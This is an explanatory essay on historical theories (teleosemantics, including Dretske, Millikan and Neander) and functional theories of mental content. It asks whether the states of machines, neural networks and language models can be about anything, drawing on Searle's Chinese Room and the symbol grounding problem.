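# Historical and functional accounts of intentionality in artificial systems

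## What does it mean for a state of a machine to be about something?

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. A person who thinks that Paris is crowded in August is thinking about Paris, even from a thousand kilometres away. Beliefs, desires, fears and memories have this property, and so in some way do maps, sentences and road signs. Philosophers disagree about whether the states of computers and neural networks have it too, and about what would give it to them. Much of the disagreement is over whether what a state is about depends partly on how the state came to exist, or instead on what it does now.

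The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the word "intentionality" back from medieval philosophy in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention in the everyday sense, an intention to act, is only one intentional state among many. Brentano was puzzled that the object of a thought need not exist. Caesar must exist for Cleopatra to kiss him, yet a person can admire Sherlock Holmes. Brentano also held that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality, so a machine that had it in its own right would either have a mind or prove him wrong.

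The content of a state is what it is about, or what it presents as being so, and it makes the state true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing neurons. Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content does not fit how things are. If Paris is empty this August, the thought that it is crowded misrepresents Paris, even though every neuron involved may be working normally.

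A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, closing a circuit that turns on the furnace. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, answered that this result refutes any theory that implies it. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that the bend carries some content about warmth, since the furnace depends on the bend. If a lamp heats the strip while the room freezes, the strip may be misrepresenting the room as warm, or it may be correctly registering its own temperature, and nothing in the metal obviously settles which.

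### What a theory of content has to explain

A naturalistic theory of content fits with the natural sciences and does not treat aboutness as a basic ingredient of the world. It has to explain why a state is about one thing rather than another. When a person sees a dog, the dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern leads to activity in the brain. The dog, the light, and the retinal pattern are all causes of the resulting brain state, so why is that state about the dog and not about the retinal pattern? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes this from the prior question of why the state has any content at all. It notes that the debate has tended to neglect the prior question, but that question is hard to avoid when the system is a thermostat.

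The theory must also leave room for error, which the crude causal theory fails to do. On that theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. Joan has a state R that cats usually cause, but one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat. On the crude theory, however, cats are not the only cause of R, so its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Any apparent mistake can be explained away like this, by adding its cause to the content of the state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

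Correlation alone cannot explain how a state can be wrong about the world. Smoke means fire only if there was a fire, whereas someone can think there is a fire when there is none. One repair is to say that a state's meaning depends only on what causes it in normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out Fodor's objection that, even if a state means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason why it keeps that meaning in bad light, when foxes also cause it.

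Finally, the theory has to explain how parts that have no content can together produce it. A single transistor switching on is not about anything. Paul Grice proposed in 1948 that a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This may be right about speech, but it explains meaning by intentions and recognition, which are already about things. A naturalist must ultimately explain content using only causes, selection or organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, no proposal has won general agreement, and the recurring problem is that proposals reintroduce semantic notions.

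### Original, derived and intrinsic intentionality

A road sign is about the bend ahead only because people made it and read it as a warning. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it has its content only because of other intentional states. Original intentionality does not come from other intentional states, and human thought is the usual candidate for it. For example, people could think about percentages before anyone agreed on what the percent sign would stand for. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental* credits the distinction between derived and original intentionality to John Haugeland. Its example of the derived kind is books, whose sentences are about things only because of the minds of author and reader.

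Strictly, "intrinsic" content is content that does not depend on an interpreter. This is a separate matter from where the content came from, but the literature often conflates the two. Searle treats "original" and "intrinsic" as one property. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, contrasts "intrinsic" meaning with meaning that is "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads, a phrase that covers both where the meaning came from and who has to interpret it. But content can arguably be derived without depending on a present interpreter. For example, a diary's content comes from its author's thoughts, and the diary arguably still records what she meant even if nobody can now read its language.

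The philosopher Daniel Dennett blurs the distinction between original and derived intentionality by holding that all intentionality, including our own, is derived. His reason is that attributions of intentionality are tools for predicting behaviour. But this is a point about interpreters, and someone who predicts a chess program's moves by treating it as wanting to protect its queen does not give the program that desire.

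The word "intrinsic" can also mislead, because metaphysicians use it for a property that depends on nothing outside the thing that has it. Most defenders of teleological theories deny that content is intrinsic in this sense, since they think that two people who are physical replicas from the skin inwards can differ in what their thoughts refer to. They can still consistently hold that content is original and that no interpreter confers it. It is safest to use "intrinsic" only to mean independent of interpreters.

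### Two families of theory

On a historical account, a state's content depends partly on the history of the state or the mechanism behind it, such as what caused it, what natural selection favoured, or what learning retained. The best-known version is teleosemantics, which explains content by functions, usually understood as the effects for which something was selected. It is appealing as an account of error. A mechanism can fail to do what it was selected for, so the state can fall short of a standard set by facts about the past.

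On a functional account, a state's content depends on its present causal role or organisation, including what causes it, what other states it leads to and what behaviour it guides. The past matters only through its effects on the present. This view extends functionalism to content. Functionalism holds that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, much as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a computer's state might represent kiwis because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless". Some functional accounts consider only such internal links, while others include present connections to the outside world, so the distinction between historical and functional accounts is not the same as the distinction between what is outside the head and what is inside it.

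### Three senses of "function"

Much confusion here comes from the word "function". In the selected-effect sense, the function of a heart is to pump blood, because ancestral hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, and this led selection to preserve hearts. A trait's function can change as selection changes. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but flight is no longer their function.

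The causal-role function of a part is the contribution it now makes to what the whole system does. Robert Cummins gave the classic statement of this idea in 1975. Investigators can work out a part's causal role by analysing how the system's parts produce its overall activity, without knowing anything about the system's origins.

A mathematical function assigns exactly one output to each input. Harnad's thermostat, which turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it, realises a function from temperatures to two settings. The function does not specify how the device works. A stored table of answers and a step-by-step calculation can realise the same function with completely different internal organisation, which is why functionalism about the mind is more than a claim about inputs and outputs.

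These senses of function apply differently to a heart that has stopped. The heart still has the selected-effect function of pumping, which is why we can say it has failed. It no longer has the causal role of pumping if a causal role consists in what this particular heart is disposed to do. Some philosophers instead define the role by what is statistically typical for hearts, so that their accounts allow for malfunction. The heart's mapping from inputs to outputs has also changed.

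We also attribute functions to artefacts based on what their designers intended, as when we say that a thermostat's function is to keep a room warm. A theory of original intentionality would be circular if it relied on functions of this kind, because the designer's intention is itself about something.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's 1980 paper made these questions pressing for computers. Its target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a customer finds his hamburger burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, a detail not stated in the story. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

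Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself shut in a room with stacks of Chinese text and an English rulebook for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more Chinese. He follows the rules and passes characters back, and the rules are so good that readers outside take the replies for a native speaker's. He does everything that the computer does and understands none of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the argument gives the reasoning roughly like this:

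1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle also argued more generally that a program determines which symbols follow which, but not what they stand for. In his view, any intentionality computers seem to have is derived, because it lies in the people who program and use them. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, but he denied that running a program is enough. He thought intentionality depends on the physical powers of the brain, as photosynthesis depends on a particular chemistry, and he left it to empirical research whether other materials have the same powers.

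According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and works outdoors. Nothing in the system then lies outside him, and he still does not know the Chinese for "hamburger". Critics such as Ned Block and David Cole deny that this makes the man identical with the system. They argue that the result would be more like two minds in one head, and that we could learn nothing about the other mind from the English speaker's ignorance. Searle thought that this assumed what it had to prove, but his confidence that there is no second mind might be open to the same objection.

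In the robot reply, the computer has a body with a camera and limbs, so its symbols have causal links to the things they supposedly stand for. Searle noted that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more shapes to match. Fodor replied that a causal link that runs through a little man with a rulebook may be the wrong kind, but that this doesn't show that every causal link is.

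The robot case matters most for theories of content because it exposes the assumption that meaning requires awareness. Searle asks whether the man understands, and so whether anyone in the story is aware of what the symbols mean. On both historical and functional accounts, a state can have content without anyone being aware that it does, and Dennett accordingly accuses Searle of confusing meaning with consciousness of meaning. It is also questionable whether a running computer is "just syntax". David Chalmers parodies the inference from a program's being syntactic to a running computer's lacking meaning: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake. A running computer is a physical system with causes and effects, and on both kinds of account, any content it has is to be found among them.

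### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad turned Searle's challenge into a problem for engineers and psychologists. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone would go from one set of characters to another without ever finding out what any of them meant. A codebreaker might escape by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, but someone who had only the dictionary from which to learn a first language could not. Harnad argued that a system that only manipulates symbols by their shape is in this position. The symbol grounding problem is how its symbols could have meaning that does not depend on the meanings in our heads.

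Harnad thought the symbol grounding problem could be solved. In his account, a system first forms sensory copies of its inputs, such as the shapes that horses cast on the eye, which let it tell inputs apart. It then learns to detect the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else. The word "horse" names the category it has learned to detect, and grounded symbols can be combined to define new ones.

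Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the two challenges differ in scope. Searle's argument is meant to cover neural networks as well as systems that follow explicit symbolic rules, while Harnad's problem concerns only the symbolic systems, and he gave neural networks a part in solving it. Grounding is also narrower than aboutness. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) notes that Harnad's version concerns how symbols connect to physical things, and people also think about many things that aren't physical. Still, the problem continues to be discussed beyond the programs that prompted it, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to text on the grounds that words are symbols too.

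### Networks, weights and training

The systems now at issue are mostly neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, which depends on the activations of the units that feed into it. In a common design the rule is

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and g is a fixed operation such as replacing negative results with zero. A positive weight makes one unit raise another's activation, and a negative weight makes it lower it. Activations change with every input, while the weights ordinarily stay put once training is over. Patterns of activation are therefore natural candidates for the vehicles of passing contents, rather as patterns of neural firing are in the brain.

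The network's weights are set by training rather than written by hand. A computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers train the network on vast quantities of text, adjusting it to make the word that actually came next more probable. For example, the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" goes up. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model to a purpose, using examples of instructions carried out well, people's ratings of answers, or rewards for completing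 tasks.

Training affects the finished model only through its weights. Two networks with the same design and weights will compute the same probabilities from the same text, even if one network's weights came from months of training and the other's came from a random-number generator that happened, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, to produce the same values.

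## How could a history of causes or learning give a state its meaning?

If Judy and Trudy are identical twins and Judy stood in front of the camera, the photograph is of Judy. Resemblance cannot explain this, since the picture looks equally like both sisters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories credits Dennis Stampe with drawing attention to such cases in a 1977 paper that helped start the modern interest in causal theories of content. Whom a photograph shows depends on a past event, so two indistinguishable prints may show different people. Saul Kripke applies a similar idea to words in his view that a name refers through a chain of uses leading back to its bearer. Historical theories of content apply the idea to brain states and, potentially, machine states.

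### Too many causes

The simplest theory of this kind is that a state means whatever causes it. On this theory, Joan could not mistake a fox for a cat. The disjunction problem extends beyond misidentified animals. A blow to the head, a dose of LSD, an electrode, or someone asking what kind of animal is called Fido might also cause a state that we would like to mean "dog". If all of these causes are part of its content, the state is true whatever produces it and so rules nothing out.

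We can't determine what a state means by choosing its most frequent cause. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau (2016) supposes for the sake of argument that fast clouds and low aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls, because a false alarm only makes the monkeys look up, while a missed eagle may kill one. Most such calls would be wrong, but they would still seem to be about eagles. We need a standard that picks out one cause as the right one, however rare it is.

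Functions might supply the standard. The height of a mercury column depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. Whether it measures temperature or pressure depends on what it is for. Similarly, a brain state might mean "dog" because its function is to register dogs. But a thermometer gets its function from its designers, so historical theories need a past process that gives things functions without anyone intending it.

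Natural selection is one process that could give a state its meaning. Suppose a mutation gives some rabbits neurons that fire at the sight of dogs and make the rabbits freeze. These rabbits escape more dogs and leave more young, until the whole population has the neurons. The neurons are now there because they responded to dogs, so on this account their firing means that a dog is present, and firing at a stuffed dog is an error. The other main candidate is learning, and Dretske's theory began there.

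### Dretske: information, learning and recruitment

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from information, which he thought had existed in the world before there were any minds to interpret it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory of his 1981 book. Let r be a signal, such as the reading on a fuel gauge; let s be its source, the tank; and let k be what the receiver already knows about the source. Then r carries the information that s is F if and only if

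P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, there is no chance that the tank is empty. The reading must also add to what the receiver already knew. Finally, the connection between the signal and what it carries information about must be lawful. A thermometer that reads 72 degrees carries information about the room it is in and not about another room that is also at 72, because it would still read 72 if the other room were colder.

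Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that something is F and the information that it is G, each with probability 0.91, but not the information that it is both, since that probability could be as low as 0.82. Second, information would be lost in transmission. A copy of a copy should carry whatever the original carried, but two links at 0.91 each may leave only about 0.83 from end to end. Third, information is supposed to be something one can gain knowledge from. If I draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, I do not know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag.

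Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that the requirement was a mistake, but not one that was fatal to Dretske's general plan. Real gauges sometimes stick, and Dretske acknowledged the worry that few signals would meet the standard. He connected this worry with the idea that only some possibilities of error are relevant.

Unlike a belief, information of this kind cannot be false. A belief's content is also narrower than the information a signal carries. A signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and a sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing may also carry the information that someone is pressing the button. Something has to select one piece of information and keep it as the state's content even when the state later fails to carry it.

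In the 1981 theory, a state gets its meaning through learning. A child learning about dogs develops an inner state that responds to them, and the state's content is the kind of information it developed to carry. If good lighting and a careful teacher ensure that only dogs set it off during the learning period, it comes to mean "dog". When a fox sets it off later, the child falsely believes that the fox is a dog.

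Fodor objected in 1984 that there is no principled way to say when learning stops. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on its use, and they may never stop learning. He also argued that a fox walking past on the last day of training would have set off the state, so we could equally say that the child learned "dog or fox". The teacher's intention to teach "dog" can't settle the matter, because that intention is itself about dogs. The fox objection is hard for Dretske to escape, because he defines information in terms of lawful connections, which depend on what would have happened as well as on which animals actually turned up. He could say that foxes were not a relevant possibility in the nursery, but then the child's concept would depend on whether foxes lived nearby.

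In 1986 Dretske restated his view in terms of functions, holding that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Indicating is much the same relation as carrying information. This made room for error, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories describes a case that made him doubt whether the appeal to functions was enough. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets may then be misrepresenting where the safe sediment is, or they may be correctly indicating the local magnetic field. Selection favoured bacteria that found the sediment by following the field, so both descriptions of the function seem right.

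Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to keep learning new signs of the same thing, so that there is no fixed list of nearby causes its state could mean instead. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The requirement also seems to rule out misrepresentation in innate perception, and Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988.

By then he was offering a more detailed account of how learning could give an inner state a function. Suppose a rat is in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain, C, indicates that the light is on, but at first C has no connection with pressing. The rat presses the bar now and then, gets food when the light is on, and conditioning links C to pressing. Learning has recruited C as a cause of pressing because C indicated the light. Indicating the light is now C's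 function, so C represents that the light is on. If a fault triggers C when the light is off, C misrepresents, and the rat presses the bar but gets no food.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they are the reason moving the mouse has that effect. In the rat, the light triggers today's press, and C's past success in indicating the light helped structure the rat so that C leads to pressing. Whether this means that content itself causes anything is a separate dispute.

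Recruitment improves on the learning period because it needs no teacher and no set point at which learning ends. However, it fits poorly with Dretske's strict notion of indication, which requires a probability of 1. Conditioning would presumably have built the same link if C had accompanied the light nine times out of ten, so a probability of 1 does not help explain why the rat learned. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails to produce representation, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

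### Millikan and Papineau: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's theory, which she set out in 1984, does not require a representation to be a reliable sign of anything. It is enough that it corresponded to something often enough in the past for whatever used it to benefit. Papineau developed a closely related view in the same year. Both distinguish the producer, the mechanism that makes the representation, from the consumer, the mechanism that responds to it. In the version that Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, takes as standard, content comes about as follows:

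1. A producer makes a state R.
2. A consumer responds to R with behaviour B.
3. The consumer has a selected-effect function, which is to achieve some end E.
4. R has the content C if C is the condition under which B achieves E.

When a vervet gives the leopard call, the monkeys that hear it run into trees. They look up when they hear the eagle call and down when they hear the snake call. Looking up helps a monkey to survive only if there is an eagle about, so the eagle call means that an eagle is present, even if clouds set off most of the calls. A function can go unfulfilled most of the time. Nearly all sperm, for example, die without fertilising an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs. The same account applies when the producer and consumer of a signal are both inside one animal, as when its visual system sends signals to the system that controls its movements.

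The theory partly keeps the natural idea that a sign means what its users take it to mean. As Papineau points out, if taking a sign to mean "eagle" required a thought about eagles, we would have to explain the content of that thought, and so on without end. On this theory, the monkey interprets the call by acting in a way appropriate to the presence of an eagle, without needing a further thought.

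A belief's content does not change when acting on it succeeds by luck. Suppose a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens to find a pool on the way. Its belief was still false, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and it did not do that. False beliefs that are useful are harder for the account to explain. Many people may overrate their social standing, for example, and benefit because this makes them enterprising. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes may help an animal both to hear and to lose heat, and that only the function of guiding action towards what the person wants fixes the belief's content.

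In Millikan's theory, representations also come in systems. The direction and length of a honey bee's dance at the hive correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. Past bees found food by flying where the dances indicated, and this worked because the correspondence held. The rule of correspondence has this history, and it assigns a content even to a dance that indicates a spot no bee has ever visited. Without something like this rule, a historical theory could explain only thoughts that someone had already had.

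Papineau explains human beliefs by starting with desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire behind the action. If I want food and my belief sends me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories raises several difficulties. A desire to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree has no history of success, so its content would have to come from the concepts that make it up. My trip to the fridge also depends on many other beliefs, and on conditions such as gravity that I may have no beliefs about.

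The gravity problem also arises for frogs. Certain signals from a frog's visual system make it shoot out its tongue at passing insects, and on Millikan's theory they mean that there is food at a certain place. But ancestral frogs also needed oxygen to benefit from snapping at insects, so the theory has to explain why the signals don't also mean that there is oxygen. Millikan's defenders answer that oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs, and that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal.

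Conditions that do vary are harder to exclude. The frog gains nothing if the fly carries a disease or a crow is waiting beside it, so perhaps the signal means "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing signals with such specific content only if information about infections and crows reached its eyes, and none does. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the content depend partly on the producer, whereas her earlier statements of the theory had seemed to make it depend only on the consumer.

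Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have a more basic objection, that adding a function to a correlation still doesn't make it something that could be true or false. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, answer on Millikan's behalf that she does not build content out of correlation. They illustrate a signal that tracks the world with a car that turns on its headlights when a sensor registers that the light has dropped. If the lights stay off at dusk because the signal does not match the light level, we can trace the failure to the mismatch. For Mann and Pain, a signal's content is the state of affairs it is supposed to correspond to, so the signal can be wrong. In the car, engineers decided what the signal is supposed to correspond to. I think their reply is a fair answer to the charge that there is no room for error, though it won't persuade someone who wants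 "supposed to" to mean more than "did so when it helped in the past".

### What does the frog's signal mean?

A healthy frog snaps at anything suitably small, dark and moving, including specks of dirt. If its signal means "fly" or "food", a frog that snaps at dirt has made a mistake, but if the signal means "something small, dark and moving", the frog was right even though it got no food.

Fodor used the case in 1990 to argue that selection does not determine which of these contents the signal has. Suppose that flies are the only small, dark, moving things where frogs live. Then whenever snapping at a fly helped a frog, so did snapping at a small, dark, moving thing, and we can describe the signal's function either way. But if the content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained content in naturalistic terms.

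Dropping the artificial assumption does not solve the problem, because traits contribute to survival through long chains of effects. Karen Neander gave the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, so they could climb to higher ground and reach richer pasture. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. The frog's signal likewise responds to a small dark thing and helps the frog catch it, which gets it into the stomach and puts nutrients into the blood. Papineau asks why the signal doesn't then mean "stomach filler" or even "reproduction enhancer".

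Dretske's theories fit the frog badly. If evolution wired the signal to the tongue, as philosophers usually assume, the frog had no learning period and no recruitment took place in its lifetime. If we allow that evolution can confer the function of indicating, the frog is in the same position as the bacteria, because its signal indicates the fly by indicating a small dark thing, and indicates that by indicating a pattern of light.

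Papineau's reply appeals to the specific function of each part of an organism. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Pumping blood also helps to circulate oxygen, but if oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may lie in the lungs. Similarly, the system that controls the frog's tongue has performed its function once the tongue catches the insect, even if the frog cannot swallow it. Papineau concludes that the signal means there is a flying insect in a certain direction. He had earlier argued that the content was indeterminate, but this idea, which he took from Neander, changed his mind. It rules out "stomach filler" and "nutrient source" as contents. But I don't think it decides between "flying insect" and "flying bit of food", since these describe the same stage of the process.

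Neander herself reached a different answer, because she looked to the producer. In her account of perception, a state R of a sensory system means that C is present under two conditions:

- Past selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favoured producing R in response to something nearer, such as a pattern of light, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

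The second condition is meant to rule out the possibility that the signal represents something at the retina. The first condition determines what the frog's signal means. Frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The ancestors' eyes were sensitive to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the signal means. A healthy frog that snaps at dirt therefore makes no mistake, but a frog with a damaged thalamus may mistakenly try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

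Paul Pietroski made up a story in 1992 that favours Neander's theory over Millikan's. The kimu are simple creatures that were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an enjoyable state that occurs in response to red. It leads them up the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state means something like "no snorf here". But the kimu would run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one. On Neander's theory the state means "red".

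Millikan accepts the odd result and holds that a state need not represent what triggers it. Papineau suspects that readers are picturing kimu with ordinary colour vision, which the animals could also use to find apples or avoid blood. He says the theory might well assign the content "red" to the state in such kimu, because the state would have to serve many ends at once. If seeing red only ever helps them get away from predators, "no snorf" is less absurd. I find this persuasive about the simplest kimu, but it makes content depend heavily on how many uses an animal has for a signal.

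Part of the dispute seems to be about what we want contents to explain. Neander wanted them to fit the science of vision, which describes the brain as picking out surface features first. Papineau wants them to explain when behaviour succeeds, and a frog gets fed when there is an insect in front of it. The frog's history includes both the surface features and the insects, and does not determine which of them is the content, so each theory has to add a rule for choosing one.

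Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, argues that a theory of content should start from both what an animal can detect and what is useful to it. Theories that start with what is detectable tend to assign contents too close to the sense organs. Those that start with what is useful tend to assign contents such as "fertile mate that will not die before reproducing". Martínez instead identifies the content with whatever explains why the detectable and useful properties keep occurring together. In the frog's pond, small size, dark colour, movement and nutritional value occur together because there are flies, so the frog's signal means "fly".

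Others have proposed different solutions. Nicholas Agar combines the candidate contents into "small, dark, moving frog food". Karl Bergman accepts that the content is indeterminate, but thinks the indeterminacy is mild, rather like that of a vague word, and that human beliefs do not share it. On his view, it is unsurprising that philosophers disagree about the frog, since there is no single right answer.

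### Shea: more ways to acquire a function

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory keeps the link between content and success but drops the strict division between producer and consumer, because in a brain with many interconnected parts the same region may do both jobs. Shea starts with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. To be robust, an outcome must occur in response to different inputs and under different conditions. The closing of a plant's flowers is not robust if only a change in temperature triggers it, but it just about qualifies if a change in light does too. An outcome becomes stabilised through natural selection, through learning, or by having helped the system itself to persist.

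The system must also produce the outcome through internal states that are usefully related to the world. A state might correlate with something outside, or the relations among several states might mirror relations among outside things, as the layout of a map mirrors a town. The states get their content from the relations that explain how the system performs its task. The frog's task is presumably catching food, so Shea's theory should give an answer close to Millikan's or Papineau's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories suggests that Shea's theory may also share their trouble with overly specific contents. Some critics think too many systems meet Shea's conditions, and the flower-closing plant shows how little robustness the conditions require.

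### Which past does each theory require?

These theories disagree about what kind of past a state needs, and the disagreement matters more for machines than the one about flies.

| Theory | Is evolution of the lineage enough? | Is learning by the individual enough? | Other sources of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1981 (belief) | No | Yes, and it is required | None |
| Dretske, 1988 | Not for content that explains behaviour | Yes, and it is required for such content | None |
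| Millikan | Yes | Yes | Cultural selection; functions derived from the mechanism that made the state |
| Papineau | Yes | Yes | Traits inherited without genes; derived functions |
| Neander (perception) | Yes | Not on her definition of functions in physiology | None in that definition |
| Shea | Yes | Yes | Helping the system itself to persist; deliberate design |

There is good reason to count learning, as well as natural selection, as a source of functions. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape the brain finely enough to fix what individual neurons respond to, and natural selection certainly did not give anyone a concept of skyscrapers. Papineau treats learning as a kind of selection within one lifetime, in which the brain keeps some responses and loses others. A response that is kept has the function of producing the effects that led to its being kept. Justin Garson goes a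 little further and argues that selection can occur without copying, as long as some items are kept rather than others. On that view, competition among connections in a single brain could give them functions.

Functions can also pass from a mechanism to its products. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been. That colour still has the function of matching the branch behind the animal, because selection favoured the mechanism for matching whatever is there. Millikan applies the same idea to new bee dances, and Papineau to new thoughts. Martínez doubts that a single dance has a function of its own. If a dance sends the bees to the wrong place, he thinks the mechanism, rather than the dance, ought to have done otherwise. But he agrees that a new state can get its content from the function of the mechanism that produced it.

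Computers have no genes, so if only genetic evolution could confer the right functions, nothing in a machine would have original content, however it behaved. If learning by an individual is enough, a network's states could have such content only if adjusting its weights is the relevant kind of learning. Papineau holds that computer languages, like codes, get their content from their designers, because people built them to represent. Shea counts deliberate design as a source of function, but a function that comes from an engineer's intentions can ground only derived intentionality. He also counts contributions to a system's own persistence, which may be easier for a machine to satisfy. If a robot's battery sensor has led it back to its charger often enough to keep it running, the sensor has helped that robot persist and so has some of the history that Shea requires, whether or not anyone trained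 the robot.

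## How could present organisation alone give a state its meaning?

Dretske, Millikan, Papineau and Neander all appeal to history to settle what a state is about. Their opponents think a full enough description of what the state does now, or would do, could settle it instead. Many of these opponents start from functionalism, but functionalism is primarily a theory of what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain. Functionalists disagree about what makes a belief the belief that it will snow.

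### Functionalism about mental states

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists identify a mental state by its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In the entry's simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to make a creature wince, feel anxious, believe its body is damaged and want the state to end. On this account, anything in such a state is in pain, whether the state consists of neurons or silicon.

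Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates the idea with a two-state machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In S1, a dime gets a Coke and leaves the machine in S1, while a nickel gets nothing and moves it to S2. In S2, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. These rules form a table that specifies S1 and S2 only by how they connect coins, Cokes and each other, and leaves open what they are made of. Nobody thinks that the machine in S2 wants a nickel, but Hilary Putnam and other early functionalists thought that a mental state was a state of this kind in a vastly larger table.

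Later functionalists mostly start from a psychological theory, either common sense or a scientific one, and remove its mental vocabulary by a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Block's toy theory is that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" and "worry" with variables gives a definition:

x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes F₂ and the cry "ouch", F₂ causes brow wrinkling, and x is in F₁.

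The definition defines pain and worry together, in terms of skin, cries and brows, without mentioning anything mental or anything about the past. Block points out that a system's organisation at a given time consists in what it would do at that time, in any state and given any input. A system that existed for only an instant could have the same organisation as a person.

### A state's role and its content

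Julian believes that it will snow tomorrow, and Maria wants it to. Their states have the same content, but his is a belief and hers is a desire. Functionalism explains this difference well. Beliefs come from perception and from other beliefs, desires depend on needs and goals, and the two combine to produce action. It is much less obvious that these roles can also explain why both states are about snow. A functionalist about belief could follow Millikan here, and say that Julian's state is a belief because of its present role but is about snow because of the history of the mechanisms that produce and use it.

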